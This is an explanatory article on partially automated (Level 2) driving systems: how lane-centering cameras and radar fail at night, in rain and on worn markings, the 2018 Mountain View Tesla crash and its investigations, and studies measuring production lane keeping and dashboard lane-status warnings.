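# Failures of partially automated driving at night and on poor roads, and what crash records show about human supervision

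## How partial automation divides the driving between car and person

Partial automation is driver assistance in which a car steers and controls its speed at the same time, while the person in the driver's seat stays responsible for the driving. Tesla sells it as Autopilot, Ford as BlueCruise, and many other carmakers offer a version. It combines two older functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. Lane centering uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers continuously to keep the car midway between them. (The broader term, lane keeping assist, also covers systems that only nudge the car back when it drifts.) The person still has to watch the road, spot hazards, notice when the automation has gone wrong, and take over.

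Partial automation is also commonly called Level 2. The name comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driving is divided between car and person.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
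| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Car does one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2 | Car | Person | Person |
| 3 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | Car, in certain conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, in all conditions a person could manage | Car | Car |

The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* gives an older wording of the scale, in which a Level 3 system monitors the surroundings and the person has to respond to "a request to intervene". Level 2 does not guarantee such a request. The system may fail without warning because it may not detect the hazard it would need to warn about.

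The scale assigns roles rather than describing how people behave. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on. That person "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". The label "Level 2" therefore specifies who should be watching the road, even if no one is.

Carmakers design each system for certain roads, speeds, light and weather. For Level 2, these operating conditions are typically free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, according to SAE Update (2022). The system may still switch on in other conditions. The standard's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, lists deciding whether it makes sense to switch the system on as one of the driver's tasks. On a wet night, the driver has to judge what a camera can detect, which driving tests don't cover.

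### One second at 70 mph

A 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) with BlueCruise switched on covers about 31 metres in one second. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal body that investigates selected crashes, describes this car in detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

A camera at the top of the windscreen films the road. Three radar units behind the front bumper and two at the rear send out radio waves and pick up the echoes. A stored map supplies the shape of the road. A second camera, on the steering column, faces the driver, and a sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel.

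Software then has to turn the images into lane lines. Babić, Babić and colleagues (2021) describe the usual sequence in *A Comparison of Lane Marking Detection Quality and View Range*. The software corrects the exposure and removes shadows, picks out features that could belong to a line, fits a line or curve to them, and checks the result against earlier frames so that one bad image does not disrupt the steering. The commercial camera used in their tests, a Mobileye 630, processed 15 frames a second, so a car travelling at 70 mph would move about two metres between frames.

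The radar measures distances and closing speeds. The software combines these with the camera's detections, a step engineers call fusion, to work out which vehicle, if any, is ahead in the same lane. It then uses the lane lines and the lead vehicle to plan a speed and a path, normally along the middle of the lane. Finally, it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

The steering has limits of its own. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLKA*, a study of lane keeping in production cars, give the sideways acceleration that a car needs to follow a bend as

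a = κv² − φg

where κ is the curvature of the path (one divided by the radius), v the speed, φ the car's roll angle and g the acceleration of gravity. Because speed enters as a square, going from 50 to 70 mph in the same bend nearly doubles the first term. Many manufacturers cap the force that the system may apply to the steering, so that it cannot startle or overpower the driver. The price is that in a tight bend the system may identify the lane correctly and still run wide.

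An error in an earlier stage of the system passes to the later stages, and the resulting steering command contains no sign that it is wrong. Wang and colleagues recorded a merge where the software steadily detected lines on both sides, but one of them was the wrong line, and the car steered toward the middle of a lane that did not exist.

At the same time, the Ford's inward-facing camera monitors the driver by estimating where they are looking. The first alert comes once the driver has looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels about 156 metres in five seconds.

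### What darkness, weather and old paint do to a camera

On an unlit road at night, a car's camera depends on the car's headlights and on the lamps and reflectors on other vehicles and along the road. A car with its tail lights on is visible from far away, but a dark barrier or a broken-down car with no electrical power is hard to detect until the headlights reach it. Ford's owner's manual warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night.

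NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it, assuming very hard braking on a dry, level road. Most of that distance grows with the square of the speed, and the distance is longer on a slippery surface.

Cameras generally detect things less well in the dark, but lane paint is an exception. Road crews mix glass beads into the paint or scatter them on it, and each bead reflects headlight light back roughly toward the car. Asphalt does not reflect light this way, so at night the line appears bright against a nearly black road, without the shadows, patches and scenery visible around it by day.

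The camera's measured advantage at night is modest. Babić and colleagues drove 120.8 km of rural Croatian road once by day and once by night, in dry weather, and left out stretches with street lighting. On three of the four roads, the camera failed to find a line more often by day than at night. Their main figure is 12% more such failures by day, which is probably a relative change, since the gap was at most 7 percentage points on any road. In the paired comparison, the camera did better at night on two roads and by day on the other two. It could follow the middle line farther by day, for an average of 39 metres against 34 at night. At the top test speed of 80 km/h, a car covers 34 metres in about a second and a half.

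The age of the paint seems to have mattered far more than the time of day. On three of the roads, the middle line was less than six months old, while the edge lines were all more than a year old. At night the camera missed the middle line in about 18% of readings and the edge line in 48%. The authors inferred the effect of age without measuring the paint's reflectivity, but the inference is plausible because traffic wears away both the paint and the beads. When a line is missing, people look at the other line or the car in front, but Wang and colleagues found that production systems often did not use either.

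Rain reduces the night-time advantage by creating reflections that software could mistake for lane markings. For *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) filmed nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway by day and night, dry and wet. White lines still stood out more from the road on a wet night than by day, but the wet surface also reflected a traffic sign, which produced bright false edges. A patch of fresh asphalt on the same stretch caused false edges by day but not at night. A road that passes inspection in one condition can therefore cause detection errors in another. The stretches were nearly straight and the rain was light, so heavier weather could well be worse.

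Glare from a low sun can make bright areas of the image spread over their surroundings, an effect engineers call light bloom. Sunlight reflected off the pavement can also hide lane markings or create false ones. Fog, snow and heavy rain obscure the markings. White lines on pale concrete are hard to detect even in good weather because they contrast so little with the road.

Roadworks combine several of these problems. Crews lay temporary lines while traces of the old ones remain, and the US Department of Transportation (2019) lists overlapping old and new markings among the things that confuse cameras, along with tar seams that can look like lane lines on wet roads at night. German work zones use yellow temporary markings, which stand out well by day. Biermeier and colleagues found that they stand out less after dark because they look less yellow when they reflect headlights. A system that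 relies on colour to tell the temporary line from the old white one therefore has less colour difference to use at night, when many crews are working.

### Why radar does not fill the gap

Radar works in the dark, and its strength is measuring speed. When a car doing 70 mph comes up behind a lorry doing 50, the radar measures a closing speed of 20 mph, which very little else on the road shares. But a stopped car has a closing speed of 70 mph, the same as road signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and automotive radar often measures shape and height too coarsely to tell them apart.

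If the car braked for every such echo, it would brake hard for overpasses, with traffic close behind. Manufacturers therefore discount stationary echoes unless something else confirms them. Ford designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control not to slow at all for stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is traveling above 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms and needless sudden braking. That concern is reasonable, but the design relies on the driver to respond to stopped vehicles at those speeds, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

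The camera has to confirm what the radar detects, but at night the camera is less reliable than the radar. The software may ignore a strong, correct radar echo from an unlit car because it has no matching camera image.

### Hands-free driving and emergency braking

Hands-free systems sound like a higher level of automation. They are still Level 2, and the driver's duties do not change. What changes is how the car checks on the driver, and usually where it allows the feature to run. BlueCruise has both modes:

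| | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | No restriction by road type | Certain mapped roads with entry and exit ramps |
| Driver check | Steering-wheel force and gaze | Gaze |
| Top cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

Both modes need visible markings on each side of the lane. In the first mode, a warning appears after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, and a driver whose eyes point forward may still not take in what is ahead. The studies of driver attention are the place to look for how well checking the hands or the eyes works.

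Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes when a collision appears imminent, whether the person or the car is steering. SAE International excludes it from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't take over any of the driving for a sustained period. In the Mach-E, it turns on every time the car starts, but the driver can switch it off for the trip, and BlueCruise will run without it.

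People often credit partial automation with the safety record of emergency braking. The NTSB notes that research shows emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, but that it remains uncertain whether adding automated steering improves safety further. Emergency braking uses the same front camera and radar as the cruise control, so it is not an independent backup. Ford also requires more certainty for an emergency stop than for a warning, because a false stop is dangerous. A scene that causes the cruise control to fail is therefore quite likely to cause emergency braking to fail too.

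### The two US agencies and the path to a recall

Much of the public evidence about these systems comes from two US federal bodies with very different powers, NTSB and the vehicle safety regulator. NTSB reconstructs selected crashes, states a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. In 2022 it asked for alcohol detection systems in all new vehicles. It classed the regulator's response as unacceptable in November 2023 and was still repeating the request in 2026.

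That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports from manufacturers under its Standing General Order, investigates defects and can order recalls. Legally, a defect is safety-related if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash.

NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how a case develops. Staff first screen complaints from the public, more than 6,000 a month on average, together with data that manufacturers must submit. They then rank possible defects by frequency, severity and whether a typical driver would notice the fault coming. Warning makes a large difference on the agency's sample chart, which has five steps of frequency. A fault that can kill or severely injure gets the top rating at the second step if it gives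 no warning, but only at the fourth if it does.

Investigators normally open a formal case with a preliminary evaluation, sending the manufacturer a detailed request for information and analysing the answer. If they need more, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which can involve vehicle tests, crash inspections and questions to other manufacturers. NHTSA aims to finish the first stage within eight months and the second within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

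Most investigations that find a defect end without a formal finding because the manufacturer files a recall report while the investigation is under way. NHTSA records this as an "influenced recall". If the manufacturer refuses to act, the agency can send a recall request letter, then make a formal decision and order the recall. Owners get the repair free. If the agency doubts that the repair has fixed the problem, it can open a recall query, which is an investigation of the recall itself.

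## Mountain View, 2018: a car follows worn lane lines into a barrier

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on hit the end of a concrete barrier on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer on his way to work, died of his injuries. The crash happened in daylight, but worn lane lines probably contributed to it.

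NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes a highway with six southbound lanes at that point. The far left lane exits to State Route 85, and Huang was in the lane next to it, which continues along Highway 101. Where the two lanes part, there is a paved wedge between them called a gore. Traffic is supposed to stay out of the gore, which leads to the concrete wall that divides the two roads. The end of the wall had a crash cushion, which collapses to absorb the energy of a collision, but another car had already wrecked it.

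### The last ten seconds

Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes without a break. Huang had set the adaptive cruise control to 75 mph, on a road with a 65 mph limit, but a slower vehicle ahead was holding the Tesla back. Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, gives the sequence that NTSB took from a memory card in the car:

| Time before impact | Distance to the cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | | The Tesla follows a vehicle about 83 feet (25 m) ahead |
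| 5.9 s | 560 feet (171 m) | Autosteer, Tesla's lane centering, starts steering left toward the gore |
| About 5 s | | The software loses the lane lines and begins following lines to the left |
| 3.9 s | 375 feet (114 m) | Cruise control no longer detects the vehicle ahead and accelerates from 61.9 mph |
| About 3.5 s | | The software picks up a line on the right with high confidence; the car is nearly centred in the gore |
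| 0 s | 0 | Impact at 70.8 mph |

NTSB's preliminary report had put the start of the steering movement at seven seconds.

The acceleration was probably normal cruise control behavior rather than a separate malfunction. Cruise control had slowed the Tesla for a vehicle in its lane. Once the Tesla moved left, that vehicle was presumably no longer in its path, so cruise control accelerated toward the 75 mph Huang had set.

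Huang neither braked nor steered, although he had time to. A car braking hard from 62 mph on dry pavement needs roughly 150 to 180 feet to stop. Even with the car accelerating, a driver who looked up 3.9 seconds before impact would have had roughly two seconds to start braking and still stop short of the barrier.

### How a gore can pass for a lane

Lane centering needs a line on each side of the car. Ahead of a left exit, a single line separates the exit lane from the through lane. At the gore, this line splits in two. The right branch remains the left edge of the through lane, and the left branch becomes the right edge of the exit lane.

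Near the split, the two branches lie close together, and software that detects lines by their contrast with the road may select the wrong one if the correct one has faded. The lane then appears to widen to the left, so its calculated middle shifts left and the car steers toward it. Once the car is inside the gore, it again has a clear line on either side.

The log fits this account fairly well. By the end, the Tesla was tracking the two eight-inch-wide lines that mark the edges of the gore as if they were the edges of a lane. But the steering began almost a second before the software lost the lane lines, so losing them cannot be the whole explanation. The software may already have been following the wrong left-hand line while still classifying it as valid.

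NTSB staff told the board that they could not pinpoint why the car steered left, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. They thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras, and a vehicle ahead that was closer than normal. That vehicle was 83 feet ahead, a little under one second of travel, and at that distance it would hide much of the paint beyond it.

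Tesla's own descriptions of Autopilot are consistent with this account. Mountain View Voice's *Tesla settles lawsuit over 2018 Mountain View crash that killed Apple engineer* (2024) quotes a deposition by the Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak: "If there are clearly marked lane lines, the system will follow the lane lines." The company also said that Autopilot was "particularly unlikely to operate as intended" where markings are worn or lanes branch off, and the Mountain View gore had both conditions.

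Another such place was Highway 92 in Hayward, California, where a Model S on Autopilot struck a lane divider in September 2017 without injuring its driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also drove a Model S on public roads. In *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018), IIHS testing manager David Aylor says the car lost track of the markings and started to drift, and crossed lines without telling him to take over. IIHS engineers had noticed similar problems in other manufacturers' systems, and the wrong-line merge that Wang and colleagues recorded years later was much the same mistake.

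### Why the car gave no warning

The software failed to detect lane lines for only about a second and a half. It then detected a line with high confidence and measured the car as nearly centred, so its measurements showed no problem.

Neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated before the crash. A University of Texas at Austin researcher quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Tesla Autopilot System Warned Driver to Put Hands on Wheel* said the radar "must surely have sensed the highly reflective crash attenuator", meaning the cushion. The radar may well have done so, but the software may have discounted the echo because the cushion was stationary. The NTSB later asked NHTSA to add roadside hardware to its tests of collision avoidance systems, which suggests that a car could do well in those tests without detecting a barrier.

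Earlier in the drive, Huang had received two visual alerts and one audible alert to hold the wheel. Just before the crash, the car had detected no hands on the wheel for only six seconds. That was too short to trigger an ordinary reminder even under the schedule Tesla introduced after the crash, which allowed 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph.

Besides changing the schedule, Tesla improved the software's recognition of faded markings. Another update made alerts come sooner when the driver's hands were off the wheel and the software had neither a valid lane line nor a vehicle ahead, or when it detected an unusual line. Tesla also added a camera-based feature that warns the driver and brakes when the drivable space ahead ends.

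It is hard to say whether the new alerts would have saved Huang. The Tesla lacked both a lane line and a lead vehicle for only about 0.4 seconds, so a useful alert would have depended largely on the software treating the gore's lines as unusual. The drivable-space warning seems more relevant because it did not depend on lane lines. But it gave at most 2.5 seconds' notice, and Tesla intended it mainly to alert drivers and soften impacts at highway speeds.

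### Hands on the wheel as a test of attention

The Model X monitored whether its driver was engaged using torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. According to Fortune's *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (2018), it detected Huang's hands for 34 seconds of the last minute before the crash, and not at all in the last six seconds.

Steering-wheel torque doesn't reliably show whether a driver is holding the wheel or watching the road. Hands resting evenly on the wheel may produce no measurable torque, so "no hands detected" doesn't prove that the hands were off. More dangerously, one hand hanging from the rim produces torque wherever the driver is looking. So does a weight, and IIHS now tests whether one can fool these systems. Ensar Becic, an NTSB specialist in human performance, told the board that torque was "a poor surrogate measure" for monitoring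 the driver. A camera aimed at the face gives more direct evidence, though the two Ford crashes of 2024 exposed weaknesses in camera monitoring too.

A game was open in the foreground on Huang's phone during the trip, and the phone network recorded a data transmission less than a minute before the crash. If he was playing during that minute, the car still detected his hands on the wheel for more than half of it.

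KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot* reports that investigators could not establish what had caused the phone's data transmissions, and an open app does not show where someone is looking. Huang's family denies that he was playing a game. In 2020 NTSB wrote that his distraction was "likely" from a game. Its 2026 report on the Ford crashes drops the qualifier and calls Mountain View "a clear example of intentional misuse", but the passage cites only the 2020 investigation, so the earlier wording is safer. There is much stronger evidence that he was not watching the road, since he did nothing as the car left its lane and sped up.

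He also knew about the fault and had told his wife and brother that Autopilot veered toward this same barrier on his morning commute. According to NTSB documents quoted by the Antigua Observer, he mentioned it to a Tesla service technician while the car was in for a door problem. The car's data support his account, showing that Autosteer made a similar movement there at about 9:31 a.m. on 27 February while the sensor registered his hands, and that he corrected it.

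The torque reading differed between the trip when the driver corrected the car and the trip when he crashed, so it is weak evidence of attention rather than none. Knowing exactly where the system failed did not protect him. Each successful correction may have made the fault feel manageable, although nobody can check that now.

### The road authority's share

A car had hit the cushion 11 days before Huang did. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage, and the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans), which maintains the highway, had not replaced the cushion. Photographs dated 20 March, three days before Huang's death, show it demolished, according to the trial minutes of the Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024). NTSB concluded that Huang would probably have survived if Caltrans had repaired the cushion.

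NTSB separated the cause of his death from the cause of the crash, and listed the cushion as contributing to the severity of his injuries.

Caltrans had also been slow to repair a barrier involved in an earlier crash. In January 2016, in darkness and rain, a bus driver on Highway 101 in San Jose mistook a gore for the connector lane he wanted and drove into the barrier at its end. Two passengers died. NTSB blamed missing reflective markers, Claims Journal (2017) reported, and Caltrans had not painted the gore with the stripes or chevrons that road crews often use. The barrier had gone unrepaired for 44 days, according to CBS News' *NTSB Urges California To Fix Highway Safety Barriers Faster*. In 2019 NTSB asked California for a plan to guarantee timely repairs, including ways to track whether the state followed it.

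The bus crash also shows that a badly marked gore can mislead a human driver. Aylor said Autopilot had proved no better than human drivers at avoiding such mistakes. But a commuter who misreads a junction once will usually get it right the next time, whereas Huang's car kept steering toward the same barrier.

### Probable cause and the official response

In February 2020 the NTSB's board unanimously found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and Huang failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. It also found that the Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his engagement had contributed to the crash.

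NTSB then made nine recommendations. It asked phone makers to lock out distracting functions while a vehicle is moving, and asked Apple to ban its employees from non-emergency phone use while driving. It asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring systems, and asked NHTSA to require such systems. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, and the ease of using it outside the conditions it was designed for, created an unreasonable risk.

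That June, NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. It also rejected an older request, which NTSB had repeated, for a way to verify that manufacturers confine these systems to suitable conditions. It objected, with some justification, that roads, weather and light vary too much for one simple test, that the systems differ widely, and that software updates keep changing them. But NHTSA also relied on the rule that drivers must remain fully engaged, even though NTSB had just investigated a death in which the driver was not.

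By March 2026 the United States still had no standard for driver monitoring. NTSB then replaced its two requests to NHTSA with a more detailed one, and closed its request to SAE International because SAE never responded.

### Tesla's defence and the lawsuits

Tesla blamed Huang within a week. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), the company said he had received hands-on warnings earlier in the drive and had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier. Both claims are broadly consistent with NTSB's timeline, but no warning sounded as the car headed for the barrier. NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation that April for releasing information before the agency had vetted it.

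Tesla's statistics are weaker. The company said its customers had driven this stretch on Autopilot about 85,000 times since 2015, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla claims missing safety barrier played role in deadly crash*. That figure counts trips, presumably including those on which Huang had to pull the car back. Tesla also compared one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware to one per 86 million across all US vehicles. The first figure covers miles driven whether or not Autopilot was on, and the second includes much older vehicles.

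Huang's family sued Tesla and Caltrans in 2019, arguing that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before trial, for an undisclosed sum and without admitting liability. It maintained that Huang had been playing a game and knew from earlier swerves that the car was not fully autonomous.

The claim against Caltrans went to a jury that month. On Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Special Verdict Form* (2024), filed on 28 May, the jurors appear to have answered "no" when asked whether Caltrans had known of the danger for long enough to protect against it. If they did, the form's instructions required them to stop before the questions on whether the Model X was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and how to divide the fault between Caltrans, Tesla and Huang. In August 2025, a jury in a case over another Autopilot death assigned 67% of the fault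 to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

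## Lane keeping measured on worn, wet and dark roads

Crash investigators reconstruct a few seconds on one road. To find out how production cars handle poor roads in general, engineers at the University of South Florida rented cars at Tampa's airport, let them steer, and recorded the results. Their public dataset, OpenLKA, includes the wrong-line merge that resembled the Mountain View crash. Another team has since used the dataset to check whether drivers can tell from the dashboard that the car has stopped detecting the lane.

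### Recording production cars in Tampa

The engineers mounted a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that hobbyists fit to their own cars, behind the windscreen and connected it to the car's internal data network. The device can steer a car, but here it only collected data. It filmed the road and copied the messages passing between the car's computers, including the steering angle, whether lane keeping was active and, in some makes, whether the car had detected each lane line. The device's vision software, openpilot, estimated the car's distance from the lines.

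The collection holds 389.1 hours of driving in 62 models, according to Wang and colleagues. Three drivers recorded 323 of those hours in 19 rented models, from makers including Honda, Toyota, Tesla, Ford, Kia and Hyundai, mainly on two interstates and a rural two-lane road. Volunteers around the world supplied the other 66 hours. The volunteers' share includes ordinary human driving, although the paper's summary describes all 389 hours as steered by lane keeping. The 2022 Hyundai Ioniq 5 accounts for almost 15% of the total and appears in some of the worst examples, perhaps only because the team drove it most.

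The team deliberately chose difficult routes, so the recordings cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for everyday driving. GPT-4o, an AI model, labelled the weather, light and lane markings from the video. Its labels matched human labels more than 94% of the time on a sample of 2,000 images, and where they differed, it tended to rate conditions as worse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, counted a car as off course when it was more than 0.25 metres from the middle of the lane, and as a critical failure when it was more than 0.65 metres away or lane keeping disengaged. A car 1.9 metres wide centred in a 3.35-metre lane has about 0.7 metres to spare on each side, so when it is 0.65 metres off centre its wheels are close to the line. On straight, clearly marked roads in good visibility, cars stayed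 within 0.2 metres of the middle.

The researchers sorted the failures by the stage of the system that went wrong:

| Stage | Failure | Recorded example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The software misses a line or picks the wrong one | On pale concrete, a car strays 0.4 m right, then 0.8 m left |
| Planning | The software has usable lines but chooses a poor path | At a merge, a car moves 0.4 m left and lane keeping disengages |
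| Control | The steering does not follow the path closely enough | On a sharp left bend, a car runs 1.2 m to the right |

### When the camera loses the paint

The pale concrete road in the table had white lane lines. The car drifted left while a large lorry was passing on that side, and the driver had to take over. The car's own detection readings switched between no line, a faint line and a lane departure. Openpilot's confidence was also very low, which suggests that the road itself was hard to read and that the fault was not specific to one manufacturer's camera.

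Road authorities can add black paint to make white lines stand out on concrete, but how well this works seems to depend on the pattern. Wang and colleagues found that white lines with black borders sometimes disrupted the steering. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) found that tracking on a Texas highway was better with white stripes each followed by a black stripe than with bordered or plain white stripes. Sun glare reduced tracking for every pattern they tested.

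In a sudden Florida downpour, one car drifted more than a metre to the right as its detection of the lines weakened. Lane keeping disengaged about three and a half seconds into the recording, and the driver, who could not see well, slowed down. Elsewhere, a car stopped detecting the worn edge lines on both sides and strayed 0.8 metres. Wang and colleagues report that glare from direct sun also made cars steer erratically.

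On roads chosen for their difficulty, visibility problems such as faded paint and poor contrast accounted for more than 60% of the recorded disengagements. This is a share of failures, so estimating the chance that lane keeping will fail on a faded road would also require knowing how many miles of faded road the cars handled without trouble.

### When the lane changes shape

Lane keeping can still fail on clearly painted roads where the road widens, splits or merges. In one recording, the right-hand line split in two, one branch following the main road and the other a side road. The detection probability for that line fell below 0.2, and the car veered right toward an exit until the driver intervened.

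The Ioniq 5 in the table detected the lines clearly at its merge but still moved off course as the right side of the lane changed. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the middle of its lane where a road split. Wang and colleagues suspect that Ford's software follows the unchanged left line there, but this is hard to check because they could not decode the Ford's lane detection signals. The two cars were also on different stretches of road, so the recordings do not show that the Ford would have managed the merge where the Ioniq 5 moved off course.

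Pike and colleagues drove a Ford, a Tesla and a Toyota with lane centering through more than 30 test sites around Minneapolis, by day and by night on low beams. At one interchange, the Ford followed the dashed line on its left onto the left-hand road, by day and at night. This fits the guess that a car may follow the left line, which would help where an exit opens on the right and hurt where the road divides to the left.

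At most motorway sites, all three cars drove normally. Most problems occurred at ramps and at turn bays, the short extra lanes for turning traffic, where cars drifted toward the opening or drove into it. Dotted lines across the opening made this less common at exit ramps but did not eliminate it. At one site on Interstate 94, the Tesla and the Toyota each followed an edge line left toward barriers when they should have crossed a dashed line and gone right. Pike and colleagues also confirmed that these systems will drive along a gore if they can enter it and track the line on either side, as Huang's Tesla did at Mountain View.

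The cars had different weaknesses. On two stretches of Interstate 35W, the Toyota had trouble detecting the lines day and night, and the driver had to steer to keep it in its lane. The Ford and the Tesla drove the same stretches normally. A driver who has learned what one car can handle may therefore misjudge another.

### Bends, and worn lines on bends

Besides capping the steering force, manufacturers may limit how quickly it can build up, and speed makes this limit bite sooner. A faster car needs more force in a bend and also reaches the tighter part of it sooner. At constant speed, with no change in the road's banking, the force has to build up at the rate

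dT/dt ≈ K v³ × dκ/dx

where T is the steering torque, K a constant for the car, v the speed and dκ/dx how quickly the curvature κ increases along the road. At 70 mph, the car has to build up the torque 2.7 times as fast as at 50 mph. Wang and colleagues think that such limits may be why the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide.

On average, bends have a much smaller effect. Across the recordings, cars drifted about 8 centimetres toward the outside of a bend for every 0.01 per metre of curvature, the difference between a straight road and a bend with a 100-metre radius. The 1.2-metre excursion was far outside that trend. The straight-line fit probably also underestimates drift on the sharpest bends. It gives about 0.4 metres of extra drift at a 20-metre radius, whereas Wang and colleagues report deviations of almost 1.5 metres on sharper bends.

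Skilled human drivers in the collection tended to move slightly toward the inside of a bend, which left them room for error. Lane-keeping systems stay in the middle and then drift outward, which is toward oncoming traffic on a right-hand bend on an American two-lane road.

Faded paint makes this worse, because a car already running wide may also stop detecting the line it should steer back toward. Wang and colleagues tested this on closed roads, with experienced drivers who supervised but did not intervene. On a sharp bend with worn lines, the car crossed into the oncoming lane and seemed likely to leave the road.

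The researchers also trained software to predict failures from road and driving conditions. It predicted higher risk on curves tighter than a radius of about 167 metres (a curvature of 0.006 per metre) and at speeds above 60.7 mph. The speed cutoff is less precise than its decimal place suggests, because speed varies with the type of road and the cutoff comes from these particular drives rather than from repeated runs at controlled speeds.

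### Checking the lane status on the dashboard

Drivers cannot see what the camera detects, so the car usually shows a small lane symbol on the dashboard that changes when it stops detecting the lane lines. Drivers may learn to ignore the symbol if it changes needlessly, and they get no warning if it stays the same while the camera is failing.

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this status on 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of OpenLKA driving. They used 13 car models from three makers: eight from Toyota and its Lexus brand, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. Other makes broadcast no lane status that the team could decode. All the clips came from OpenLKA's collection of difficult driving.

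For each second, they recorded three signals with a yes-or-no value:

| Signal | When it counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Lane status | The car reports the lane as "not detected" |
| Openpilot | Its confidence in the lane line is below 0.5 |
| Driver | Within three seconds, steering force exceeds the level that the vehicle's readings stay under 95% of the time |

Toyota broadcasts its lane status as a set of display states. Hyundai sends a confidence level from 0 to 3, and Honda sends a probability. The researchers converted both to "detected" or "not detected", so the symbol in Hyundai and Honda cars may not change at exactly the moment the study assumes.

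None of the signals is always right, and nobody can establish afterwards whether the lines were readable in each second. Doctors have the same problem when they have several tests for a disease and all of them are imperfect. A latent-class model handles this by treating the truth as unknown and estimating each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree.

Here the hidden fact is whether the lane markings were hard to perceive, which the researchers call a degraded second. Three yes-or-no signals can form eight patterns, such as "yes, yes, no". The model looks for the share of degraded seconds and the error rates that best reproduce how often each pattern occurred:

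Pr(s) = π ∏ₖ Seₖ^(sₖ) (1 − Seₖ)^(1−sₖ) + (1 − π) ∏ₖ (1 − Spₖ)^(sₖ) Spₖ^(1−sₖ)

In this formula, s is a pattern of the three signals, and sₖ is 1 if signal k is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The share of degraded seconds is π. Sensitivity, Seₖ, is the share of degraded seconds in which signal k is "yes", and specificity, Spₖ, is the share of other seconds in which it is "no". The symbol ∏ multiplies the terms for the three signals. The part before the plus sign covers degraded seconds, and the part after it covers the rest.

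Sometimes the status reads "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. By the study's estimates, degraded seconds with this pattern make up 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or about 3.9%, of all driving, and other seconds with this pattern make up 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or about 0.7%. The markings are therefore probably hard to perceive when this pattern occurs.

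Multiplying the terms is valid only if the signals' errors are independent, which cannot be tested with these data. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so they supply only seven independent numbers, and all seven are needed to estimate the model's seven unknowns (π, three sensitivities and three specificities).

### How often the status missed a problem

By the model's estimate, the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of seconds, and the status read "not detected" in only 47% of those (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%).

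The researchers also counted periods of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low. In half of them, the status never changed to "not detected". When it did change, it usually did so in the first second, unlike the visibility warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which came late.

| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds with a "not detected" status | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
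| Other seconds with a "detected" status | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| "Not detected" readings that were right | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Low-confidence periods with no warning | about 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per driving hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

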